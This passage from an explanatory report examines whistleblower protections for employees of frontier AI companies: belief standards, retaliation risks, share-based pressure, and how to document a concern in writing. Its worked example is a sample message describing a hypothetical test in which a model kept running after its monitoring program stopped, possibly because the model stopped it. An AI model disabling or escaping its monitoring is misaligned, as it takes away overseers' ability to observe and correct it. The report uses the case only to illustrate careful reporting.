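Some whistleblowers Grant Thornton interviewed in Britain said that people generally don't understand what the protections are or how to qualify for them. One complained that tribunals expect "perfect concerns". Grant Thornton's *Appendices A to K* lists a related proposal to address how the reasonable-belief test has expanded. But the researchers interviewed only 14 whistleblowers, alongside employers and regulators, and held six focus groups. They acknowledged that people whose employers had handled a concern well were hard to find, so the interviews are weaker evidence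 of how often things go wrong than of what can go wrong.

The laboratory experiment on false reports is some evidence that people respond to legal protection when someone explains the rules to them, but it did not compare a rule requiring honest belief with one requiring reasonable belief.

AI employees also have reasons to stay silent that no belief standard would remove. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Employees at private companies often depend on the company to arrange share sales, so it can pressure them without firing them. Gitau and colleagues add that employees on work visas may fear losing their immigration status.

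Winning a case may not make up for any of this. Several successful claimants described their experiences negatively to Grant Thornton, and one was financially worse off than if they had never spoken up. Modesitt cites a study of corporate fraud cases in which 82% of employee whistleblowers said they had resigned under pressure, lost their jobs or seen their duties change significantly. A broader 2011 survey found that 22% of employees who reported misconduct suffered retaliation. The first figure comes from major scandals and the second from ordinary workplaces, so an employee who warns about a frontier model could plausibly face a risk closer to the first.

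Changing the standard from reasonable to honest belief would therefore probably affect employees' decisions only modestly. It might matter most to those who take legal advice before reporting, because a lawyer can tell them which standard applies and how well their evidence meets it.

### Recording the grounds for a belief

Whatever the standard, an employee can improve her position by writing down what she knew when she reported. British lawyers quoted in Solicitors Journal's *Blowing the whistle* describe claims that run into trouble because the employee raised the concern in a meeting and nobody wrote anything down, or because the evidence does not show a reasonable belief. The evaluator with the ambiguous logs could send her manager a message like this:

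> In today's test the monitoring program stopped at 14:02 and the model kept running. The logs don't show why. The model may have stopped it deliberately, or the test software may have failed. I asked for computing time to repeat the test and was refused. I believe there is a material risk that this model can escape monitoring. Our safety framework requires a second test after any monitoring failure, and I haven't found a record of one. I don't know whether another safeguard was active.

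Her message gives the time and the program's behaviour, which others can check. It also gives both explanations, which shows that she considered the innocent one, and the refused request explains why she did not rule it out. The reference to the framework connects her concern to a possible violation of SB 53. If she also wants to rely on the danger clause, she should explain how a monitoring failure could lead to harm on the scale the law requires.

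She should also state her belief as strongly as she actually holds it. Writing "The model escaped monitoring" would claim more than the logs show, and she could lose protection in Britain or the EU if she reported that to a regulator. If she adds "I'm probably wrong, but", the company could later quote it as proof that she did not believe her own report. She can express both her belief and her doubts by describing a risk.

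A message sent on the day is better evidence than a private note because it also proves that the company knew about her concern before it punished her. She should also record later events, including who replied and any sudden change in how managers describe her work. Many claims fail on causation, so the dates in these records may matter more than her analysis of the logs.

The employee should update her record if she learns new facts. If an engineer shows her a fault in the test software, she should write down what he showed her and whether it explains everything she saw. If she still plans to go to the attorney general, she needs a reason to think his explanation is wrong or incomplete.

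Keeping copies is riskier. An evaluator who sends herself the full logs may give the company a separate reason to dismiss her, especially given the trade secret exception in section 1102.5. But employees who lose their jobs often lose access to their messages, and participants in Grant Thornton's research complained that employers then held all the relevant documents. It is safer to keep a dated list of the documents and where the company stores them, without technical details, and to ask a lawyer before copying anything. In a lawsuit, her lawyer can then ask the company for each document by name.
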